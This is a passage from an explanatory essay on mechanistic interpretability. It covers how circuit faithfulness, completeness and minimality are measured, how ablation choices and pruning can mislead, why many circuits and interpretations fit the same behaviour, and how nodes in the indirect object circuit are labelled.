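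But the one-head circuit leaves out half of what the model does. The completeness check is there to catch this. It removes the same set of nodes K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every choice of K. If K is head A, removing it leaves the circuit empty, so the circuit scores 0, while the full model still has head B and scores 4. The incompleteness is 4, the worst possible value in this example.

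A real circuit has too many possible choices of K to test them all, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and found small differences. They then searched greedily for bad cases, one head at a time, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, compared with the model's whole score of 3.56. So even this unusually well-studied circuit is far from complete in the worst case.

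A check that takes less compute is to ablate the whole circuit at once and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this in *Sparse Transformer* with a small model trained on children's stories. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons alone produces 95% of that probability. With those neurons ablated, the rest of the model still produces 20% of the original probability, so something outside the circuit also favours "eat".

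The minimality check asks whether each node v earns its place:

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

A node passes if removing it changes the score substantially after at least one set K of other nodes has been removed. In a circuit with heads A and B, removing only A changes nothing, because B compensates. But if K is head B, removing A as well lowers the score from 4 to 0, so A passes.

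*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a simpler standard, local minimality, under which removing any single component must break faithfulness. Its search algorithm provably returns a circuit that meets this standard. The one-head circuit meets it, but the two-head circuit does not. A search for the smallest faithful circuit therefore tends to remove backup components, and can return a circuit that is faithful and locally minimal but incomplete.

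### How the score depends on the method

The 87% for the indirect object circuit also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole nodes by replacing their activations with averages, and had treated each token position separately. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with ones from corrupted inputs, which this literature calls resampling, gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used quite the same method.

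A circuit's score even depends on whether the results are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives (2 + 2)/(4 + 1), or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. The circuit's score on single sentences varies widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many of the individual sentences it is supposed to explain.

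The score also depends on the inputs and the metric. The circuit scores higher on sentences where the right name comes second in the opening clause than on those where it comes first. The logit difference compares only two names, so a circuit could get a perfect score while ranking some irrelevant word above both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would detect this because it compares the whole output distribution.

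Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Every sentence in the indirect object dataset calls for a name, and mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences share. A circuit can therefore score well under mean ablation without the components that determine that a name should come next. A researcher who wants those components in the circuit should use zero ablation, which removes the shared information too.

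This also explains why ACDC seemed to do so badly with resampling on the tiny transformers with known circuits. One of those models computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their answer key. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key suited to resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

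### Testing published circuits

By 2024 researchers had published a number of circuits but had no agreed way to judge whether one was good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. They applied the tests to two circuits built into synthetic models and four found in trained transformers.

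Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random example. For independence, they knock out the circuit and test whether the remaining network's score is independent of the full model's. For minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of that path's edges to measure the effect of removing an unnecessary edge. They then check whether removing each of the circuit's own edges has a larger effect.

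Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests, but none of the four discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the other two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for the indirect object task and Greater-Than failed all three. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit while keeping roughly the same faithfulness.

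A circuit that fails these severe tests can still have value. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. Shi and colleagues concluded that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

They also found that ablating the indirect object or Greater-Than circuit with resampled activations did more damage than ablating the entire model. That makes no sense if the damage measures how much of the task the ablated part performs. The effect disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead, and they attribute it to artefacts of the dataset.

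A score with such flaws could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of equally large circuits found by the same search method. They checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, also gave the full model's answer more often on fresh prompts (or, for Greater-Than, a correct answer). On four language-model tasks with resampling, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. For circuits found with EAP-IG, the figure rose from 24.4% to 46.2% when they used averages instead of resampling. Two other metrics had the same problem.

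Most of these mistakes were small. With resampling, the preferred circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average, so many of the pairs were close. The errors could be much larger with zeros. Among edited versions of the published Greater-Than circuit, scoring with zeros favoured the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, by about 26 points on average. The "better" circuit here is the one that reproduces more answers while the rest of the model is ablated, and neither measure tests whether a circuit works the way the full network does.

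Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The circuit's own components still compute normally, but they receive replacement signals from everything outside it, and some circuits happen to be less affected by these than others. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 of them, the score then ranked the right circuit higher, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 random attempts per pair, which is generous, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough.

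### Sparse transformers

All of these circuits came from ordinary networks, in which almost every weight is nonzero and any neuron may be involved in many tasks. In November 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, changed the network instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

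They wrote 20 tasks, each requiring the model to choose between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The nodes are single neurons, single channels within an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, so they are much finer than whole heads. Each nonzero weight is an edge.

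To find a circuit, they gave every node a learnable number that decides whether to keep or delete it. Deleted nodes stay fixed at their average activation over the training data. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers to reduce

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the price of a node. The aim is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

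The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the few nodes in the circuit, performance on the tasks collapsed. The circuits are therefore sufficient for the tasks when all other nodes are mean-ablated, and necessary for the full model's performance on them.

Gao and colleagues take their averages from the whole training set, which makes the test harder than resampling from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so resampling would leave the name in place and the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, they found that resampling made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits.

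They write that circuit size "is only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a day on each of three circuits, including the one that closes strings, working out by hand what the nodes do. They also admit that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. But they doubt that mean ablation makes a circuit look much better than it is, because pushing a network into unnatural states should hurt its performance far more often than it helps.

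### What pruning can get away with

That defence is reasonable for an arbitrary ablation. But pruning searches through a huge number of ablations and keeps the ones that work best, so it may well find the rare cases where an unnatural state helps. Earlier researchers had even found that masking can make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the work on models trained on simple stories and looked for this problem. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, and on the third only some sparse models did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher found problems when comparing them with the models they came from.

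One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In a nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Training on stories wouldn't teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, and the nonsense circuit presumably builds on the model's existing representation of the gender of names. But pruning still found a small circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

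Pruning removed part of the mechanism from a circuit for the real pronoun task. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word back to the name, but after pruning it spreads its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still works because pruning kept only nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the head passes on little except the name. Someone who interpreted this circuit would not learn that the head attends strongly to the name in the full model.

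Some nodes also had a different meaning in the pruned model than in the full one. In a simplified indirect object task, the model has to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matches the first person named. In one pruned circuit, a node is positive at the end of the sentence if that person is female and negative if he is male, and it directly suppresses "him". In the full model, the node's value at that point doesn't depend on the first person. Another node detects questions in a pruned model but not in the original. Showing that a node is necessary in the full model wouldn't reveal this difference, because the node could be necessary for something else.

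The clearest failure was on new inputs. The author pruned on sentences in which the two people always had different genders. On these, a circuit can either match the first person's gender or pick the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right about 89% of the time on mixed-gender sentences and 81% of the time on same-gender ones, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method.

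The author ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits almost never gave the right answer on same-gender sentences. Pruning had found the shortcut, and the loss on the sentences used for pruning couldn't distinguish this shortcut from what the model does. Runs that differed only in their starting points could also produce circuits that behaved completely differently on the new sentences.

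Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, can hide the loss of nodes from a circuit. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole stream has size 50. After normalisation, the signal is 10/50 = 0.2. A circuit that keeps only 5 of these nodes has a signal of 0.5 before normalisation. But if pruning has also shrunk the stream to size 2.5, the normalised signal is still 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The circuit looks as good as the full model although it has lost 95% of the nodes that contributed to the signal.

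The author closed this loophole by making the pruned model use the original model's scaling factors. The circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, possibly because of unlucky settings. So the loophole explains some of the small circuits, but closing it doesn't reliably make circuits faithful.

These results concern the pruning method, and the author stresses that they are little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. They also don't directly show that the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. The replication ablated nodes by setting them to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. In hindsight, the author thought averages might have been more faithful, even if that meant about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The choice of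 zeros illustrates the author's main warning that researchers who only try to get smaller circuits at a lower loss will tend to end up with misleading ones.

### Ablating in many combinations

A commenter on the replication who works on a related method had seen the same thing, and suggested a cause and a repair. In a large graph, a search can delete nodes that matter a great deal as long as their effects cancel. The repair is to stop deleting everything outside the circuit at once. If those nodes really don't matter, it should be possible to delete any combination of them:

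output of (C plus S) ≈ output of M, for every set S of nodes outside C

The usual test covers only the case where S is empty, deleting every node outside the circuit at once. Suppose 100 nodes lie outside the circuit, and 50 of them each raise the logit difference by 1 while the other 50 each lower it by 1. Deleting all 100 changes nothing, so the circuit looks faithful. Deleting a random half typically shifts the logit difference by about 5, and deleting only the 50 nodes that raise it shifts it by 50, which is the worst case. Testing random subsets therefore reveals the cancellation but greatly understates how large the shift can be.

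*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that sum to the original weights. For each input, training looks for a small set of pieces that is enough to reproduce the output, no matter how much of the other pieces is left in. An earlier version tested this with random partial ablations, while the new one searches for the ablations that do the most harm. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this also makes it safer to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network.

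The same approach could be used to prune circuits, and the commenter thinks this would remove the need to fix the scaling factors. But it is hard to decide how strong the adversary should be. Even a good circuit leaves out many tiny, unstructured effects, and an adversary that can choose a new combination of them for every input can make them add up until the circuit fails. The commenter's group limits the adversary to one combination per batch of inputs. A weaker adversary might miss real cancellations, while a stronger one might make every small circuit fail. It is also unclear whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a stricter test, a comparison the replication's author listed as future work.

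Even a perfect adversary can fail to reveal that a circuit is incomplete. In the made-up model with two heads that copy names, the circuit with only head A scores 4 whether or not head B is present, so ablating components outside the circuit doesn't reveal that head B is missing from it. To find that head B is a backup, a researcher has to ablate head A as well.

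## Why many subgraphs and readings fit the same behaviour

In the made-up model with two name-copying heads, a circuit with only head A and a circuit with only head B both get a perfect faithfulness score, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Statisticians would call this a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions together allow only one value for it. For example, if we can observe only that two numbers sum to 5, they could be 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, and observing the sum again won't help.

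Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carried this idea over to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable, in their sense, if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests for a fixed behaviour. They point out that researchers tend to take this for granted when they write about discovering "the circuit" for a task. There are really four questions here, because researchers can look for explanations in two ways. Someone who finds a circuit first and then interprets it needs to ask:

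- Does only one circuit reproduce the behaviour?
- Does a given circuit have only one interpretation?

Someone who starts with an algorithm and searches the network for it needs to ask:

- Does only one algorithm match the network?
- Does a given algorithm match it in only one place?

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections, so they could try every subgraph. They ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They also looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

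They list the results for another XOR network of the same size in more detail, which shows how one neuron can fit two gates. To read a neuron as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and count values above it as 1 and values below it as 0. For one neuron in the first hidden layer, two cut-offs work:

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
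| One 0, one 1 | between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

The neuron next to it has the same pattern with different cut-offs. Computing XOR requires both pieces of information, so a researcher can read the first neuron as NAND and the second as NOR, or the other way round. Later neurons can also be read in more than one way, and this circuit has 24 interpretations in all.

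The two readings of the neuron conflict less than they seem to. The neuron's value separates three cases (neither input is 1, one is, or both are), and each gate merges two of them. A label with three values would fit better than either gate, so part of the huge count comes from allowing labels only the values 0 and 1.

Méloux and colleagues tested the other search strategy with interchange interventions. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In the network with 85 circuits, they tried only two algorithms. One works out "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then combines them. The other works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect IIA, in 159 different placements between them, so the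 answer to all four questions was no.

Interventions narrowed the choice much more in the network with the two-gate neuron. It has 114,230 interpretations across 59 circuits, but only 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed the intervention test, in 12 placements. All four are ways of writing "at least one, but not both", sometimes with a redundant step. The same neuron carries "both" (or its negation) in every placement, while either of two other neurons can carry "at least one". The remaining ambiguity is almost entirely about location rather than the algorithm. One batch of small networks averaged about 107,000 interpretations and 10 placements, so the network with 159 placements seems extreme.

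As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. But the counts fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four gates. This fits the idea that learning more gates leaves a network less spare capacity for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so training isn't the only cause.

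### Do richer behaviours narrow the choice?

XOR has only four noiseless inputs, so a subgraph with a yes-or-no output can respond to them in just 16 ways. Some subgraphs will therefore get all four right by chance. Testing on more varied inputs should identify these subgraphs.

In these experiments, more varied inputs only partly ruled out competing explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. A later replication with an even smaller XOR network compared its best subgraphs on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10. Neither test clearly separated the top two. When the network was trained without noise, the subgraphs behaved very differently away from the four standard inputs, but their ranking depended on the test.

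Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The problem can therefore occur with real images, but the test is still fairly easy. The earlier layers may have mostly separated the digits before the last few layers process them.

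A language model has to get far more answers right than an XOR network, but its graph is also far larger. There are around 2^6,400 ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. Right-or-wrong answers on 1,000 test sentences can form at most 2^1,000 patterns, so on average at least about 2^5,400 subgraphs produce each pattern. This doesn't prove that many subgraphs get every answer right.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They assume that the edges' contributions to the answer are roughly additive. Because there are so many edges, some different sets of them must then have nearly the same total contribution, and a small difference in the total changes the answer only if the model was close to a tie between answers.

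### Two circuits for the same names

Chen and colleagues also looked for competing subgraphs in GPT-2 small. They first found a subgraph that could do the indirect object task with every other edge set to zero. Then they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing the first subgraph's edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. For each of the nine tasks in the study, the method found two accurate subgraphs that overlapped by 11% or less.

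Chen and colleagues describe an overlap of 96 edges (4.1%) as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. Their ablations also count against the idea that the model contains two separate working copies. When they removed only the first subgraph, about 93% of the second one's edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing. Either the second subgraph depends on the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the network outweighs its effect on the output.

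Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times and got subgraphs with 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. They take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random sets of edges of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The 11 shared edges alone also gave over 90% accuracy, and just three of them gave 86.7%.

Those three edges run from the input through the first MLP to one attention head, and from there to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, the search did find accurate circuits without those edges.

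The tiny subgraph may well be a shortcut. It leaves out the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head presumably gives every word equal weight. Wang and colleagues found that in the full model this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. If it still does so in isolation, it would lower the repeated name's score more than the other name's, because the repeated name occurs twice. The subgraph would then often give the right answer without the steps that the full model uses.

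A stricter target narrows the choice. With a different pruning method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to favour the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges. When they required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, which is still far from a single circuit. They suggest that the extra agreement comes from edges that have little to do with the task. It could also mean that the looser target leaves out part of the behaviour.

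*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models from three families. It tests every subset of the neurons that a researcher would report for a natural-language question. Other sets often suffice too when the model has low confidence in its answer, but less often when its confidence is high.

### Noise and arbitrary choices in the search

Two searches can also disagree because the measurements are noisy. Unlike a failure of identifiability, this disagreement should shrink with more data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each sentence of the indirect object task. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across sentences was about half the mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, a fast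 gradient-based method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original examples and searched for a circuit using each one. The average overlap between two of these circuits, across three models and three tasks, was 0.561, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared edges. Overlap was higher for new prompts from the same generator (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799), although the paraphrasing test left out one task. The circuits may therefore depend more on which examples are in a small dataset than on their wording.

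Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. On the Greater-Than task, two versions of the search on a one-billion-parameter Llama model returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only 3. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so there is little reason to prefer either on error rate. On the indirect object task, two circuits shared just 1 edge out of 14, but both disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the sentences, so the low overlap is a sign of a poor search and doesn't show that the model has many good circuits.

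The direction of patching also affects which components are found, even without noise. In the model with heads A and B, corrupting either head alone does nothing, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the right answer back, so only restoring finds both. Makou and colleagues note that when every component in a chain is needed, corrupting any of them breaks the behaviour, but restoring one early component doesn't bring it back. Two researchers who patch in different directions can therefore report different circuits for the same mechanism.

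Choices about how to measure overlap can create or hide agreement between circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules with random names, so they knew the task stayed the same. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, using the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit. The overlap was 0.666, which suggests the two models share much of a mechanism.

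However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order, which favoured the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. Even two searches on the same model agreed only slightly more than the baseline, at 0.78 to 0.80 against 0.75 to 0.77.

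The circuits were still informative. Sheng and Fu found nodes that were in the circuit for a compound proof but not in the circuits for its simpler parts. Ablating these nodes in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the five compound tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed above 99%. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the type of circuit, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline with any overlap score.

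### Several mechanisms in one dataset

All of this assumes there is one behaviour to explain. A researcher defines the behaviour by writing a dataset, and the model may handle different examples in different ways. Rai and colleagues first tested this by mixing two tasks, addition and "entity binding", in which the model must recall which object is in which box. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition.

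A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes task. Nearly all of its edges were also in one or both of the circuits found for each task separately. Someone who saw only the scores could take it for one mechanism that handles both tasks.

Rai and colleagues then wrote variants of single tasks, such as sentences with three people instead of two, and checked whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 when tested on the first object but only 0.27 on the eighth.

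The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. A one-way failure might only mean that the harder variant needs extra parts. Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer here, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

Their remedy is to group examples by which edges matter for each one and then search for a circuit in each group. In all seven of the clearest pairs, the grouping largely separated the two variants, and in four of these the circuits also clearly specialised in different variants. For the other pairs, the results were not consistently better structured than those from random groups. Grouping can reveal that a dataset mixes mechanisms, but it can miss subtler mixtures, and someone still has to work out what each group has in common.

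### Accepting several explanations

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On the pragmatic view, several circuits can be good explanations if each helps people predict or control the network. Explanatory pluralists add that many explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues designed their comparison to exclude such cases, so their rival explanations address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but disagree about the steps or where they happen.

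Physics also has rival explanations that fit the same behaviour. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. If two explanations of a network predicted the same results for every input and every intervention, no experiment on the network could distinguish them, and accepting both would cause no practical problems.

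Circuits that fit the same behaviour usually aren't very similar. The pronoun circuits from repeated pruning runs behaved the same on the sentences used to find them but differently on new ones. The difference can also matter for control, because someone who disables one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour needs to know whether the network has another way to produce it.

If both heads really copy the name, a complete circuit includes both. But combining every circuit that works could make the explanation unmanageably large. The union of Chen and colleagues' 20 subgraphs contains nearly a quarter of GPT-2 small's edges.

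### Choosing the simplest

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and circuit searches already favour small subgraphs. Preferring simplicity rules out many explanations, including the formulas for XOR with redundant steps, but it doesn't determine which of several equally simple explanations is right. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry has to rank them equally.

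Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to dismiss an explanation. The simplest circuit can also be the wrong one. The three-edge subgraph for the indirect object task, for example, makes more mistakes than the full model and may depend on a shortcut. Simplicity is a reasonable way to decide which explanation to test first, but it doesn't show which one is correct, because the network may have learned a clumsy or redundant method.

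### Adding constraints

A stricter test can eliminate explanations that passed only because earlier tests were weak, but it may still leave several. In the replication with the smaller XOR network, the author swapped either a subgraph or everything outside it between runs on different inputs, and measured which outputs changed. Several subgraphs tied on sufficiency and necessity, but one set of neurons scored highest on completeness and independence. Several ways of wiring those same neurons together still got identical scores.

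Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and show that any component it leaves out has no causal effect. Constraints on the translation between network and algorithm also matter, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted translation can always match the two perfectly.

Other proposals call for stable circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that the circuit stays the same under small changes to the dataset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* asks for circuits that are consistent across inputs to the same task and different for unrelated tasks. It finds that circuits made of individual neurons meet only the second requirement. Such tests can catch circuits that depend on which examples were sampled. But if the network uses different mechanisms for different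 examples of a task, requiring one consistent circuit would hide that difference.

Every constraint also adds an assumption about the network. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state these assumptions openly, and lists three behind activation patching: that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the score measures the property of interest. Other researchers can then test whether the assumptions hold.

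*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes the more modest goal of testing whether different methods converge on equivalent features, which researchers can do without knowing the right answer in advance. Agreement would be encouraging unless it came from something the methods share, like the tie-breaking rule that made two different models appear to use the same heads.

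## What it takes to say what a node means

Even if a stricter test left only one circuit for a task, someone would still have to label its nodes. A label can describe what makes a node active and what the node's activity does to later computation. Researchers often describe only the first, because they can do so by reading the texts on which the node is most active, but the two descriptions can be quite different.

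### Causes and effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is most active on sentences about business and finance, especially competition, and that makes words related to war more likely when it is active. The labels "business competition" and "war" are each correct but incomplete. Together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

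An activation-based label sometimes leads to a wrong prediction about a feature's effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that is strongly active on the word "primary". Moderate amplification had no clear effect, and strong amplification made the model write "school" over and over rather than "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to record the word the model has just read, for later layers to use in predicting the next one. Amplifying another feature, in layer 22, made the model write about hair, although the words on which that feature was most active weren't hair words.

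Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote if it fed straight into the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A feature with low scores may still have a role that a list of 20 tokens can't describe.

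The distinction was also useful in practice. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, steering the model with the remaining features worked two to three times better.

### The heads that find "Mary"

The indirect object circuit has the best-known set of node labels in the field. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 heads into seven classes, working backwards from the output. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the classes work as follows:

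| Class of heads | Attention | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
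| Name mover | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | From the final "to" to the names | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the three name movers. Patching showed that they directly raise the logit difference, and on average they gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the network's representation of a name by the head's weights, which simulates a head that attends only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test doesn't depend on the task's sentences, so it supports the claim that the heads copy names in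 general.

The main evidence for the role of the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) is their effect on other heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the output from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what information the head passes on. The duplicate-token heads, for example, could be sending the name "John" or the position of the first "John". To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position signal lowered the score at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mostly pass on a position, which works like a pointer.

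Some of the labels have less evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues ran out of time to check the weights of the duplicate-token heads. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences, but the team didn't work out how they produce a position signal here. The labels also cover only attention heads, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

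The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main classes of heads and refer to published work on them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces one such answer. This makes it hard to tell whether an AI agent that labels the circuit has discovered anything.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues expected the task to fail when they knocked out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun copying the right name. The researchers picked the eight of these heads with the largest effect and called them backup name movers.

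The label "backup" describes what these heads do when the name movers are missing, but gives little information about what they normally do. In the intact model, four of them behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Similarly, a label can fit a node only in a pruned model, as with the node that tracked a person's gender in the pruned model but not in the full one.

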